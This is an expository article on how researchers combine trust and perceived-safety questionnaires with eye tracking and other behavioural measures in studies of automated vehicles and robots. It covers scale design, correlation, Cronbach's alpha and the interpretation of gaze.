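# Combining questionnaires with gaze, timing and other behavioural measures in studies of people and autonomous systems

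## Trust, perceived safety and observed behaviour

Studies of how people react to automated vehicles, robots and AI advisers usually collect two kinds of evidence. Participants rate how much they trust the system or how safe they feel, and cameras, sensors and log files record where they look, how fast they respond and whether they let the system carry on. Suppose a driver watches a video while an automated car drives, and afterwards rates their trust in the car at 6 out of 7. The eye-tracking record shows that the driver looked up from the video every few seconds.

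A researcher who had only the questionnaire would conclude that the driver trusts the car, but one who had only the gaze record might conclude the opposite, because people who trust a machine have less reason to check on it. Drivers differ a good deal in how much they look away from the road during automated driving, and *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, offers trust as one possible reason. The questionnaire rating may overstate the driver's trust, or the driver may trust the car and still look up, from habit or because a crash would be so serious (a later section tests these and other explanations). The two results may also be compatible, depending on what "trust" means.

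### Attitudes, feelings and actions

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Because the definition requires uncertainty and vulnerability, someone who watches a robot from behind glass, with nothing at stake in what it does, may have an opinion of the robot but has no occasion to trust it.

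Other researchers have defined trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some have defined it as the resulting behaviour. If trust is the behaviour, the driver who keeps looking up does not trust the car, and the rating of 6 is a mistake. If trust is an attitude, the rating and the glances are evidence about different things and can both be accurate. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because behaviour also has other causes, such as workload and self-confidence, and defining trust as behaviour makes it impossible to separate their effects from those of trust.

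Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near or inside a system. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) surveys 114 papers and adopts a definition that combines the danger a person perceives with the comfort they feel. Actual safety depends on the real chance of harm, so people can feel more or less safe than they are. A factory worker may flinch from a robot arm that could at worst bruise them, while a passenger may doze in a car whose sensors fail in heavy rain.

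Perceived safety also differs from trust, though the two overlap. A pedestrian can feel safe beside a slow delivery robot without trusting it to bring the parcel to the right door. Rubagotti and colleagues recognise this wider sense of trust, which includes relying on a robot to complete its task, but limit their survey to trust that the robot will do no harm. Comfort is less closely tied to safety, since something like a hard seat can reduce it. Rubagotti and colleagues found no unified terminology in the field and describe this as a major obstacle in their search for papers. Readers should therefore check what questions participants answered before comparing the results of two studies of "trust".

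Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system or acting on its output. A driver who switches on automatic steering relies on it, whatever the driver thinks of it, and a doctor who follows an AI adviser's suggestion under time pressure relies on the adviser even while doubting it. Monitoring means checking on the system by looking at the road or at whatever else the system controls. People often rely and monitor at once, as when a driver leaves the steering to the system but keeps checking the road. For simplicity, Lee and See treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging the automation, but they add that in practice it often comes in degrees.

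Researchers can observe reliance directly, but not trust, as *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper on the theory and measurement of drivers' trust, points out. In *Measuring trust*, Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that a questionnaire is still the more direct measure of trust, because trust is an attitude. They consider behaviour only a proxy, since a person can act in a trusting way without trusting. The argument is sound, but a more direct measure is not necessarily more accurate, and Alsaid and colleagues grant that people's reflective answers are imperfect measures. If trust is defined as an attitude, a researcher who wants to infer it from gaze data has to show that gaze varies with trust.

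### How trust guides reliance

There is good reason to expect trust and behaviour to be somewhat related. Lee and See write that "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they explain why with a model that borrows a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver sees the car take several bends without trouble and comes to believe that it steers well. That belief leads the driver to trust the car, then to intend to let it drive, and then to switch the system on.

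A person's intention to use an autonomous system depends on their trust in it, their workload, the effort of engaging it, the risk they perceive and their confidence in their own skill. Curiosity can also affect the intention, since operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a machine behaves. An operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it may still fail to do so because they lack the time to turn it on or make a mistake in setting it up.

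Some of the clearest evidence is for self-confidence. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. In an experiment with a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident in themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. So two drivers who both circle 6 on a trust scale may behave quite differently, even if both answered accurately.

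Reliance also affects trust. People learn what a machine can do largely by using it, and with some machines they have no other way to learn. An operator who runs a pump by hand does not see how the automatic controller would have run it. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. One operator trusts the controller just enough to try it, sees it work and trusts it more, while another stays with manual control and never gets the evidence that might change their mind. People who already trust a machine highly may check it less often, miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. Lee and Moray, whose 1994 work the review describes, modelled this process with an equation that follows operators over time. It accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the overall pattern of reliance. This is a strong result, but it concerns changes over time in a simplified laboratory plant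 and does not imply that the more trusting of two people will rely more on a machine.

Likewise, how much a person looks at an automated system depends on their other tasks as well as their trust in it. In experiments that Lee and See cite, people whose only task was to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but people with several other tasks were prone to miss them, and experienced pilots did no better.

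### The driver's duties under partial and conditional automation

The meaning of a glance also depends on what the driver should be doing. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used as a reference, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most research on drivers' trust and attention concerns levels 2 and 3.

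In partial automation (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch for hazards, supervise the system throughout and step in when necessary. In conditional automation (Level 3), the system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise and may do something else, but must take over when the system requests it and react to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre. At Levels 4 and 5, the system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help.

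The standard distinguishes monitoring, supervising and receptivity, which people conflate in everyday speech. Monitoring is checking on the road or the system. Supervising is monitoring plus responding when something is wrong. Level 3 requires only receptivity, which means being able to notice a signal without watching for it, as people notice a fire alarm. Monitoring does not require unbroken attention either, because drivers of ordinary cars look away briefly to tune a radio and still drive competently.

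These levels describe the design of the system and the role its designers give the driver, not how capable the car appears or what the driver actually does. Mercedes, for instance, has a system that can take a car from start to destination through city streets, but DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that the company classes it as Level 2, so the driver still has to pay attention. A driver who does not pay attention still has that duty.

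How to interpret the glances of a driver who is watching a video depends on the level of automation. Under partial automation, the driver has to supervise the system and should not be watching a video at all, so looking at the road only every few seconds counts as too much reliance. The same glances count as unusual caution under conditional automation, where the video is allowed and the driver doesn't have to monitor the road. Readers can't tell which interpretation applies unless the study reports both the level of automation and what the researchers told participants about their duties.

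### A typical experiment

Researchers run these studies in driving simulators, in virtual reality, on closed test tracks and on public roads. A simulator lets them safely stage the same near-crash for every participant, but participants know they cannot be hurt, which weakens the vulnerability that the definition of trust requires. Virtual reality has the same strength and weakness, and suits studies of pedestrians because participants can step into a virtual road. Studies on tracks and roads use real cars, but researchers have less control over the conditions. In some experiments, known as Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person controls a vehicle or robot that participants believe is autonomous.

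In most designs, researchers change one feature and keep the rest constant. They might vary how often the system fails, what information it gives the driver, or whether a vehicle has an external display (lights, text or symbols that show people outside what it will do). Participants give ratings before, during or after the trial while instruments record their behaviour. Rubagotti and colleagues sort measures of perceived safety into four kinds: questionnaires, physiological measurements such as heart rate, behavioural observations, and input devices that participants use to report in real time how they feel.

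*TRUCE-AV* (2025) is a dataset on trust and comfort in automated vehicles, collected in a stationary simulator. After each driving event or uneventful stretch, participants entered a trust rating from 1 to 10 on a console, giving ten ratings in the first drive and seven in the second. A camera filmed their faces, and software extracted gaze and emotional expression 25 times a second, so one minute of driving yields 1,500 gaze samples and perhaps a single rating. *TRUCE-AV* labels the ratings "ground truth", the correct answers that a model should learn to predict from the other signals. This choice is common and practical, but in such a design gaze data can only be tested for how well they match the ratings and cannot show that a rating was wrong.

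Other studies ask their questions further apart. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants answered the same eight questions on a five-point scale before and after the experiment, and explained any answer that had changed. The main finding, given in the title, is a reason not to assume that a feeling will show on the face.

Road studies tend to be smaller and longer. Beggiato and colleagues studied 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Each drove the same route ten times over two months. *Trust in automated vehicles* reports that trust ratings rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth. A single trust rating would therefore have depended heavily on when the researchers collected it.

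### Reading a correlation coefficient

To say how far ratings and behaviour agree, most studies report a correlation coefficient, written r. It measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and runs from −1 through 0 to +1. To calculate it, a researcher takes each participant's trust rating and works out how far it lies above or below the group's average, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). The researcher does the same for the behaviour, multiplies each participant's two numbers together and averages the products:

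r = average of (standardised trust × standardised behaviour)

The correlation r between trust and reliance is positive if people who rate their trust above average also tend to rely on the system more than average. The correlation between trust and monitoring is negative if people who trust the system more look at the road less. A value near 0 means knowing one score hardly helps to predict the other.

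On a graph with one dot per participant, a correlation of r = 0.1 looks like a shapeless cloud. At 0.3 the cloud tilts slightly, which a viewer may miss unless told to look for it. At 0.7 the dots form an obvious sloping band, with many exceptions. The table puts these correlations in terms of 100 drivers taken from the more trusting half of a large group, assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped curve.

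| r | Share of the variation in reliance that goes with trust | Of 100 more trusting drivers, number who rely more than the median driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75 |

The middle column is r squared. A correlation of 0.3 can be worth knowing in a group of thousands, but it is a poor basis for judging one driver, since 40 of the 100 more trusting drivers fall on the "wrong" side. The average correlation between stated trust and reliance is low (see the section on stated trust and actual reliance).

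The correlation coefficient can miss a nonlinear relation, for instance if monitoring stays constant until trust becomes very high and then drops sharply. It also reflects only where people stand relative to one another within a group, so trust and reliance could correlate perfectly even if every driver trusts the car far more than they should.

### Why the answer matters

Too much trust and too little can both cause harm. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Safety agencies in the United States and the Netherlands have since reported crashes involving overtrust in driving automation, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Trust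 should match what the system can do, which researchers call calibrated trust, but some studies still treat the highest possible trust rating as the goal.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that one aim is to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. These tests mainly assess actual safety. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that showing a vehicle can perform the driving task does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to use it safely. The legal text also addresses behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)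 lists an amendment concerning the wording of a paragraph on gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task.

Ratings and behaviour both serve as evidence that a system is ready for the public, but either can mislead on its own. A manufacturer that looked only at ratings could take high trust for success and miss the drivers who had stopped watching the road in a Level 2 car. If it looked only at gaze, it might mistake careful drivers for distrustful ones and try to reassure them, which could reduce the monitoring that kept them safe.

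## What questionnaires record

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. A driver who rates their trust in a car at 6 out of 7 has to understand the question, recall the drive, form a judgement about the car and pick a number to express it. Each step can push the rating up or down, and the researcher sees only the final number.

### From question to number

Questions about trust in machines are easy to misread because many of the words come from relations between people. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) asked 78 people to imagine a fire in an office building, where a robot that had earlier gone into the wrong room beckons them away from an exit sign. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire that, unusually, let them mark any item as not applicable to this robot, or to robots in general. Nearly half of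 those asked to rate whether the robot was "principled" said that the word did not apply to robots at all, and over 40% said the same of "truthful" and "benevolent".

The participants who did give ratings had different reasons for them. One could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, and participants who reasoned this way often agreed strongly that the robot was genuine. Others gave low ratings, pointing out that robots have no feelings. Two people who both think of the robot as a machine with no inner life could therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

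Recalling the episode is the next difficulty. Most questionnaires come at the end, perhaps after a twenty-minute drive that was quiet except for one late braking manoeuvre. Recent and dramatic moments are easier to remember, so that manoeuvre may lower the rating more if it happens just before the questionnaire than at the start of the drive. *TRUCE-AV* reduced this problem by asking for a rating after each event, though frequent questions interrupt the drive (the section on designing a combined study discusses when to ask).

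Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, warn that people who reflect on an experience afterwards may shift their answers towards what is socially acceptable. Participants can also guess the hypothesis. Someone who meets one vehicle with an external display and one without can easily tell what the researchers are comparing, and may rate the display highly to be helpful. Bartneck and colleagues suggest mixing in dummy items, such as "optimistic/pessimistic", to hide the purpose.

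Finally, people use the numbers differently. One driver may never give a 7, while another gives it to anything that works. The middle of the scale is especially ambiguous. In a second study with 126 people, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that items many people considered inapplicable drew more "neither disagree nor agree" answers, and more zeros on a questionnaire with a percentage scale. So a middling answer may mean moderate trust or "I can't answer this". Average scores were about the same whether or not participants could opt out of items, which is reassuring for comparing groups but less so for interpreting one person's score.

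### The main trust questionnaires

George Mason University hosts the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. The database scores each questionnaire against 13 criteria for how its creators developed and reported it. The table gives these scores where they exist.

| Questionnaire | Number of items | Sample item | Database score |
|---|---|---|---|
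| Trust in Automation Scale (Jian and colleagues) | 12 | "I am wary of the system" | 46% |
| Short form of the same scale | 3 | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | – |
| Körber's questionnaire | 19 | "The system state was always clear to me" | 62% |
| Trust Perception Scale for robots | 40 | What % of the time will this robot "act consistently"? | 31% |
| Godspeed safety items | 3 | "Anxious/relaxed" | 23% (all five Godspeed questionnaires) |

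*Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?*, by the database's makers, explains that a low score means the original paper left out some of the recommended tests or did not report them, not that researchers should avoid the questionnaire.

The most popular trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale (also called the TIAS or the TPA), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and, less obviously, "I am familiar with the system". To get a single score, researchers subtract the rating for each negative statement from 8, then average all 12 numbers.

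According to the database's entry on the scale, the original paper gave no definition of trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested single words and later turned them into statements, but it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Later researchers have filled some of these gaps, with mixed results. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues report in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original version skews ratings upwards. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

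### One factor or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two had correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 in their data. If they were right, a single average loses nothing, but if trust and distrust are partly separate, the average doesn't show whether a low score comes from suspicion or just from a lack of reasons to trust. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may have little trust in it and little distrust of it.

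In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,485 people. Each participant watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. RMSEA, an index of how badly a model fits the data, was 0.157 for the one-factor model and 0.103 for the two-factor model. The two-factor model clearly fit better. It still missed the paper's RMSEA cutoff of 0.06, but it met the cutoffs on two other indices.

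Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but much weaker than Jian's correlation. The averages also suggest that distrust is not simply the reverse of trust. If it were, people who saw the good chatbot and gave it an average of 4.57 for trust should have given it about 3.43 for distrust, but they gave it 2.31.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive, and people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Many respondents may hesitate to call a machine "deceptive" or "underhanded" even if they would never rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues prefer to treat trust and distrust as separate constructs, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because the two related differently to participants' emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust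 but only −0.17 with distrust. This supports their view but doesn't settle the question, because the emotion questionnaire also had separate positive and negative items. Reporting two scores is safer under either explanation, because a reader can combine them later.

### Shorter and longer alternatives

Researchers who want to track trust during a drive cannot keep stopping to give a twelve-item scale. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut the scale to three items, which cover the respondent's confidence in the system, the system's reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. They chose items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with participants' stated intention to use the system. All three are worded positively, so the short form avoids the dispute about factors but does not measure distrust separately.

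About 900 people took part in the four studies. They read short scenarios about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a phone plan. The system performed well or badly, or behaved with more or less integrity. In the two studies that tested the short form, participants rated the better assistant higher on both versions, and scores on both predicted agreement with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". But no participant had to follow a recommendation, and McGrath and colleagues point out that people do not always act on their intentions. They call for studies of actual behaviour. Their results support using the short form in place of the long one, but do not show whether either predicts reliance.

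Körber's questionnaire covers more topics. The database's entry, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), gives his definition of trust as an attitude combined with a willingness to be vulnerable. Respondents rate direct statements such as "I trust the system", but also whether they understood what the system was doing, whether its developers "take my well-being seriously" and whether they have used similar systems. These last three are plausible causes of trust, so an average of all 19 items would mix trust with its causes, and the groups of items are more informative when scored separately. For example, a driver who trusts the car completely but has never driven anything like it would have a lower average than an equally trusting driver with experience.

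Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale for robots instead asks respondents to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "function successfully", "tell the truth" or "keep classified information secure". These estimates are mostly forecasts of what the robot will do. A person might expect a surgical robot to succeed 95% of the time and still not trust it with their own operation, because of the other 5%. The scale also has a 14-item short form, but *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), another entry in the database, identifies only 11 of its items in Schaefer's paper. The version that Chita-Tegmark and colleagues used has three more, on functioning successfully, malfunctioning and having errors. Studies that use the short form should therefore list its items.

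The simplest option is a single question, such as "How much do you trust this car?" In their meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) note that single questions remain common. They suit repeated measurement, but one misread word or careless click affects the whole score. In a longer questionnaire, some of these errors cancel out.

### Altered questionnaires

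Two studies that name the same questionnaire may have used different versions of it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines how researchers use and change the Jian scale, and warns that changing a questionnaire can easily undermine its validation. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the original items.

Even changes that look harmless can affect a questionnaire's scores. Some researchers replace "the system" with "the robot" or "the AI". McGrath's team and Scharowski's both changed the noun. Scharowski and colleagues cite research showing that people evaluate a technology differently depending on what researchers call it, so scores for "the AI" and "the system" may differ. Researchers also sometimes use five response options instead of seven, but a 4 is the midpoint of a seven-point scale and near the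 top of a five-point one. A changed questionnaire can still be useful for comparing two conditions within a study if everyone answers the same version, but comparing its averages with those of other studies is much riskier.

### Questionnaires on perceived safety

A standard measure of perceived safety in robot studies is a set of three word pairs from the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues assembled for robot developers. The pairs are anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and quiescent/surprised, and respondents mark a position from 1 to 5 between the two words. The third pair runs in the opposite direction from the other two, so researchers have to reverse its scores before averaging. Many respondents will also rarely have met the word "quiescent".

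All three pairs describe the respondent's own state. Bartneck and colleagues assume that a person who perceives a robot as dangerous will feel tense. When 16 people watched a robot arm move at three speeds, faster movement was associated with more surprise (r = 0.70) and less relaxation (r = −0.53). The ratings clearly depend on what the robot does, but an experienced operator may be calm beside a machine they know to be dangerous, and a harmless machine may surprise a visitor. The database's entry, *Godspeed scale* (2024), also notes that the original paper reported no factor analysis.

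Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, object that the Godspeed definition of safety is mainly about emotion. Their 12-item scale adds physical risk ("How exposed to physical injury would you be?"), how menacing the robot seems, and alertness. They found that it predicted their data better than the Godspeed items did and detected changes in robot speed when participants met the robot in person. But three of their four experiments used videos instead of real encounters, so those mainly test what people imagine they would feel.

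### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Papers usually defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency: how far the answers to different items go together. For a questionnaire with k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and Cronbach's alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

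Alpha depends on the number of items as well as on how closely they agree. When all items vary equally, the formula reduces to

α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between two items. With a modest r̄ of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56, 12 items give 0.84 and 40 items give 0.94. A long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

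Alpha can also be too high. Razin and Feigh advise keeping it below 0.95, because higher values suggest that the items are redundant. McGrath's three-item form has an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between items. The form suits a quick measure of overall trust, but the second and third answers add little to the first.

A high alpha also does not show that the items measure a single thing. The first version of the Perceived Danger scale had 22 items and an alpha of 0.99, yet factor analysis found four strongly correlated groups of items. This weakens one argument in the dispute over the Jian scale. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but concluded that the full scale measures trust well enough as a whole, partly because its internal consistency was high. Internal consistency could be just as high if trust and distrust were separate but closely related.

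Above all, alpha cannot show that a questionnaire predicts behaviour, because it is calculated only from answers to the questionnaire. If researchers ask people three times, in slightly different words, whether they like jazz, alpha will be close to 1, but the answers will not help to predict who takes over from an automated car. Bias can also raise alpha. If some participants inflate every answer to please the researcher and others do not, answers to different items will correlate more strongly. Alpha is also based on a single occasion, so it does not show whether the same people would give similar answers next week. To find out whether a scale predicts reliance, researchers have to record reliance (see the section on stated trust and actual reliance for the correlations they have found).

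### Why questionnaires agree with one another

Questionnaires often correlate strongly with other questionnaires. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, analysed online answers from 1,137 people, many of them recruited through Tesla owners' clubs, charging stations and car forums. Their safety measure combined feeling safe, relaxed and not anxious. Their trust measure combined general trust in the car with trust in it to keep its speed and distance and to stay in its lane.

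The link was strong: drivers who were one standard deviation higher in perceived safety tended to be 0.69 standard deviations higher in trust (β = 0.69). This figure comes from a structural equation model, which estimates how underlying attitudes relate after allowing for random error in the answers. The ordinary correlation between the two measures was 0.45.

The safety and trust ratings came from the same people, in the same survey, on the same five-point scale. A respondent who likes high numbers, is in a good mood or wants to defend an expensive purchase will tend to rate both higher. The two scores then correlate partly because of how people answer, which is called shared-method inflation.

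Suppose that people's rating habits account for 20% of the variation in both their trust and perceived safety scores, and that the real correlation between trust and perceived safety is 0.3. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. Now suppose that the real correlation between trust and a gaze measure is also 0.3. Rating habits do not affect where people look, so they only add noise to the trust score, and the observed correlation falls to about 0.27. Trust would seem much more closely related to perceived safety than to gaze, although the real correlations are equal.

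The survey cannot show how much of the 0.69 arose in this way. Probably not all of it did, since people have good reason to trust a car in which they feel safe, and reversing the item about anxiety offsets any general habit of agreeing. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that respondents may also find it hard to tell the two concepts apart. They caution that a survey at one point in time cannot show whether feeling safe produces trust or the reverse.

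The same problem affects the survey's finding that trust predicts use of the automation, because use was measured by drivers' own estimates of how often they switched the systems on. This link was also 0.69 in a first model, and fell to 0.21 once the researchers added other predictors, such as the benefits drivers expected.

### Reported behaviour is still self-report

People go through the same four steps to answer a question about what they do as one about what they feel, even though the first looks more factual. Drivers in the survey gave an average rating of 4.34 out of 5 to the statement that they monitor their car's performance most of the time. About 62% reported always monitoring the road under partial automation, compared with 79% in manual driving, and about 1% said they rarely or never did so.

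These levels may be inaccurate. Few people keep track of their own glances, and "most of the time" could mean 55% to one driver and 95% to another. Respondents also knew the right answer, because the survey's introduction stated that they had to supervise the car and included the sentence "Your eyes remain on the road." Nordhoff and colleagues note that the answers contrast with studies and videos of drivers misusing Tesla's Autopilot, and that respondents may have wanted to look responsible.

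The drop from 79% to 62% is more credible than either figure alone, because a wish to look responsible should inflate both answers, and respondents still admitted to watching the road less when the car was steering. Researchers need a camera to measure how long respondents looked away and whether they looked up in time, since the survey cannot show either.

Nordhoff and colleagues originally intended the statement about monitoring to help measure trust, but dropped it from the trust score because it was too weakly related to the other trust items. So stated trust and reported monitoring can be only weakly related, even within the same questionnaire.

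## Gaze as a sign of trust

The drivers in the online survey of partially automated cars could only estimate how much they watched the road. An eye tracker can measure this to a fraction of a second. Some researchers hope to use eye tracking to measure trust as well, since it collects data continuously and does not interrupt the drive. Whether this works depends on how researchers turn eye movements into a score, and on whether people look at the road because they distrust the car.

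### From eye movements to scores

Most eye trackers film the eye under near-infrared light, and software works out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil. Participants first calibrate the tracker by looking at a target in a known position, which lets the software match the image of the eye to a point in the scene. The tracker then produces a stream of coordinates. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020) used tracking glasses to record gaze 100 times a second while older people rode in a small driverless pod.

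The eye rests on one spot (a fixation), then jumps to another. People take in little detail during a jump, so most analyses keep only the fixations. Stephenson and colleagues classed a sample as part of a fixation if the gaze was moving at less than 30 degrees per second. At 100 samples a second, that is a shift of less than 0.3 degrees between samples.

Researchers then divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the road ahead, the mirrors and the car's display. One or more successive fixations in the same area make up a glance. The boundaries of these areas affect the results. For example, a driver who looks at a cyclist near the kerb is monitoring the road, but an analysis with a narrow "road centre" area would record that driver as looking away.

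Some people's eyes are also hard to track. In the pod study, only 26 of the 37 people provided usable gaze data. The others had problems such as cataracts, failed calibrations or too few valid samples. These losses are not random, because eye disease is more common in older people, the group the study was about.

Even with perfect data, two reasonable ways of scoring gaze can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two drivers each watch a video for a minute while the car drives. Driver A looks up 12 times for half a second each, and driver B looks up three times for five seconds each, both at regular intervals.

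| Score | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road per minute | 12 | 3 |
| Average duration of a glance | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Total time looking at the road | 6 s | 15 s |
| Share of time looking at the road | 10% | 25% |
| Longest time looking away | 4.5 s | 15 s |

Driver A looks at the road four times as often as driver B, which suggests that A trusts the car less. But B spends two and a half times as long looking at the road in total, which suggests the opposite. Both scores are correct and useful, since frequent glances keep a driver up to date and longer ones give time to make sense of a complicated junction. However, researchers who calculate several scores and report whichever correlates with trust will find a relation too often, so they should choose one before they see the data.

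The choice also matters for safety systems that monitor the driver. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car that warned drivers if they looked away from the road centre for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, as a UN regulation requires, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, a limit from the car-testing organisation Euro NCAP. Driver A would never break the 5-second limit, but would break the 10-second limit after 11 seconds of the video.

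None of the scores in the table reflects the order in which a person looks at things. For that, some researchers use gaze transition entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict where someone will look next from where they are looking now:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) × Σⱼ p(j|i) × log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of glances that go to area i, and p(j|i) is the probability that a glance at area i leads to a glance at area j. A driver who always looks from the video to the road and back is predictable, so the entropy is 0. If the driver looks from the video to the road half the time and to the mirror the other half, and always returns to the video, the entropy is 0.5 bits. *Random Gazes, Telling Eyes* (De Bruyne, De Leersnijder and colleagues) describes low entropy as a structured pattern and high entropy as an irregular one. Entropy cannot replace the other scores, because a driver who alternates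 between video and road scores 0 whether they look up every 2 seconds or every 20 seconds.

### The argument from looking to trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, reports that researchers usually take more frequent looks at what the automation is doing as a sign that participants trust it less.

1. People check a system more if they trust it less.
2. Looking at the road is checking the system.
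3. So people who look at the road less trust the system more.

People may well check what they distrust, but they also check when a mistake would have serious consequences. A parent may look in on a sleeping baby several times a night without distrusting the cot. By contrast, drivers who thoroughly distrust a car's automation may switch it off. If researchers analyse gaze only while the automation is on, these drivers contribute little data, although they should show the strongest effect of distrust on gaze.

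Drivers can face the road while thinking about something else, and the eye tracker will still record this as monitoring. They can also check what the car is doing without looking, by feeling it brake or noticing movement in peripheral vision. The tracker misses these checks because it records only the centre of gaze.

Even if people check what they distrust by looking at it, researchers can infer trust from a lack of looking only if nothing else that affects looking differs between people. Suppose that 100 drivers are each watching a good film, and half of them trust the car. Of the 50 who trust it, 35 rarely look up. Of the 50 who don't, 20 also rarely look up, because they are absorbed in the film. Among the 55 drivers who rarely look up, 35 trust the car, or 64%, compared with 50% of all the drivers. Gaze is therefore some evidence of trust, but a researcher who classed all 55 drivers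 as trusting would be wrong about 20 of them.

### Other reasons to look

The appeal of the secondary task is one of the better-documented alternatives to trust as an explanation for where drivers look. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, used a questionnaire to divide 48 drivers into high-trust and low-trust groups, then showed them news or variety shows in a simulator. The high-trust group paid more attention to the videos, as expected if gaze reflects trust, but variety shows also drew more attention than news. A researcher who compared a driver watching the news with one watching a variety show could easily mistake boredom with the news for distrust of the car.

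People also look at things that move or interest them. In Singh, Ziat and colleagues' *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles* (2025), 20 beginner and experienced drivers completed a 17-minute simulator session. Trust was higher after the session in both groups, while glances changed with the driving conditions, particularly in response to critical events. Someone who looks up when a lorry swerves may be responding to the lorry rather than distrusting the automation. Curiosity probably matters most on a first ride, when a steering wheel that turns by itself may be more interesting than a video. Many experiments study first rides, because researchers often recruit people with no experience of automation.

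Instructions also affect gaze. Before every drive, Nkusi and colleagues reminded participants that they had to monitor the system and its surroundings, as drivers must under partial automation. A conscientious driver who trusts the car completely will still watch the road, just as a distrustful one does. Warnings from the car narrow the differences further by interrupting anyone who looks away for too long. Assigned roles can also affect gaze strongly. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which gaze alone was enough to identify which of two pilots was flying and which was monitoring.

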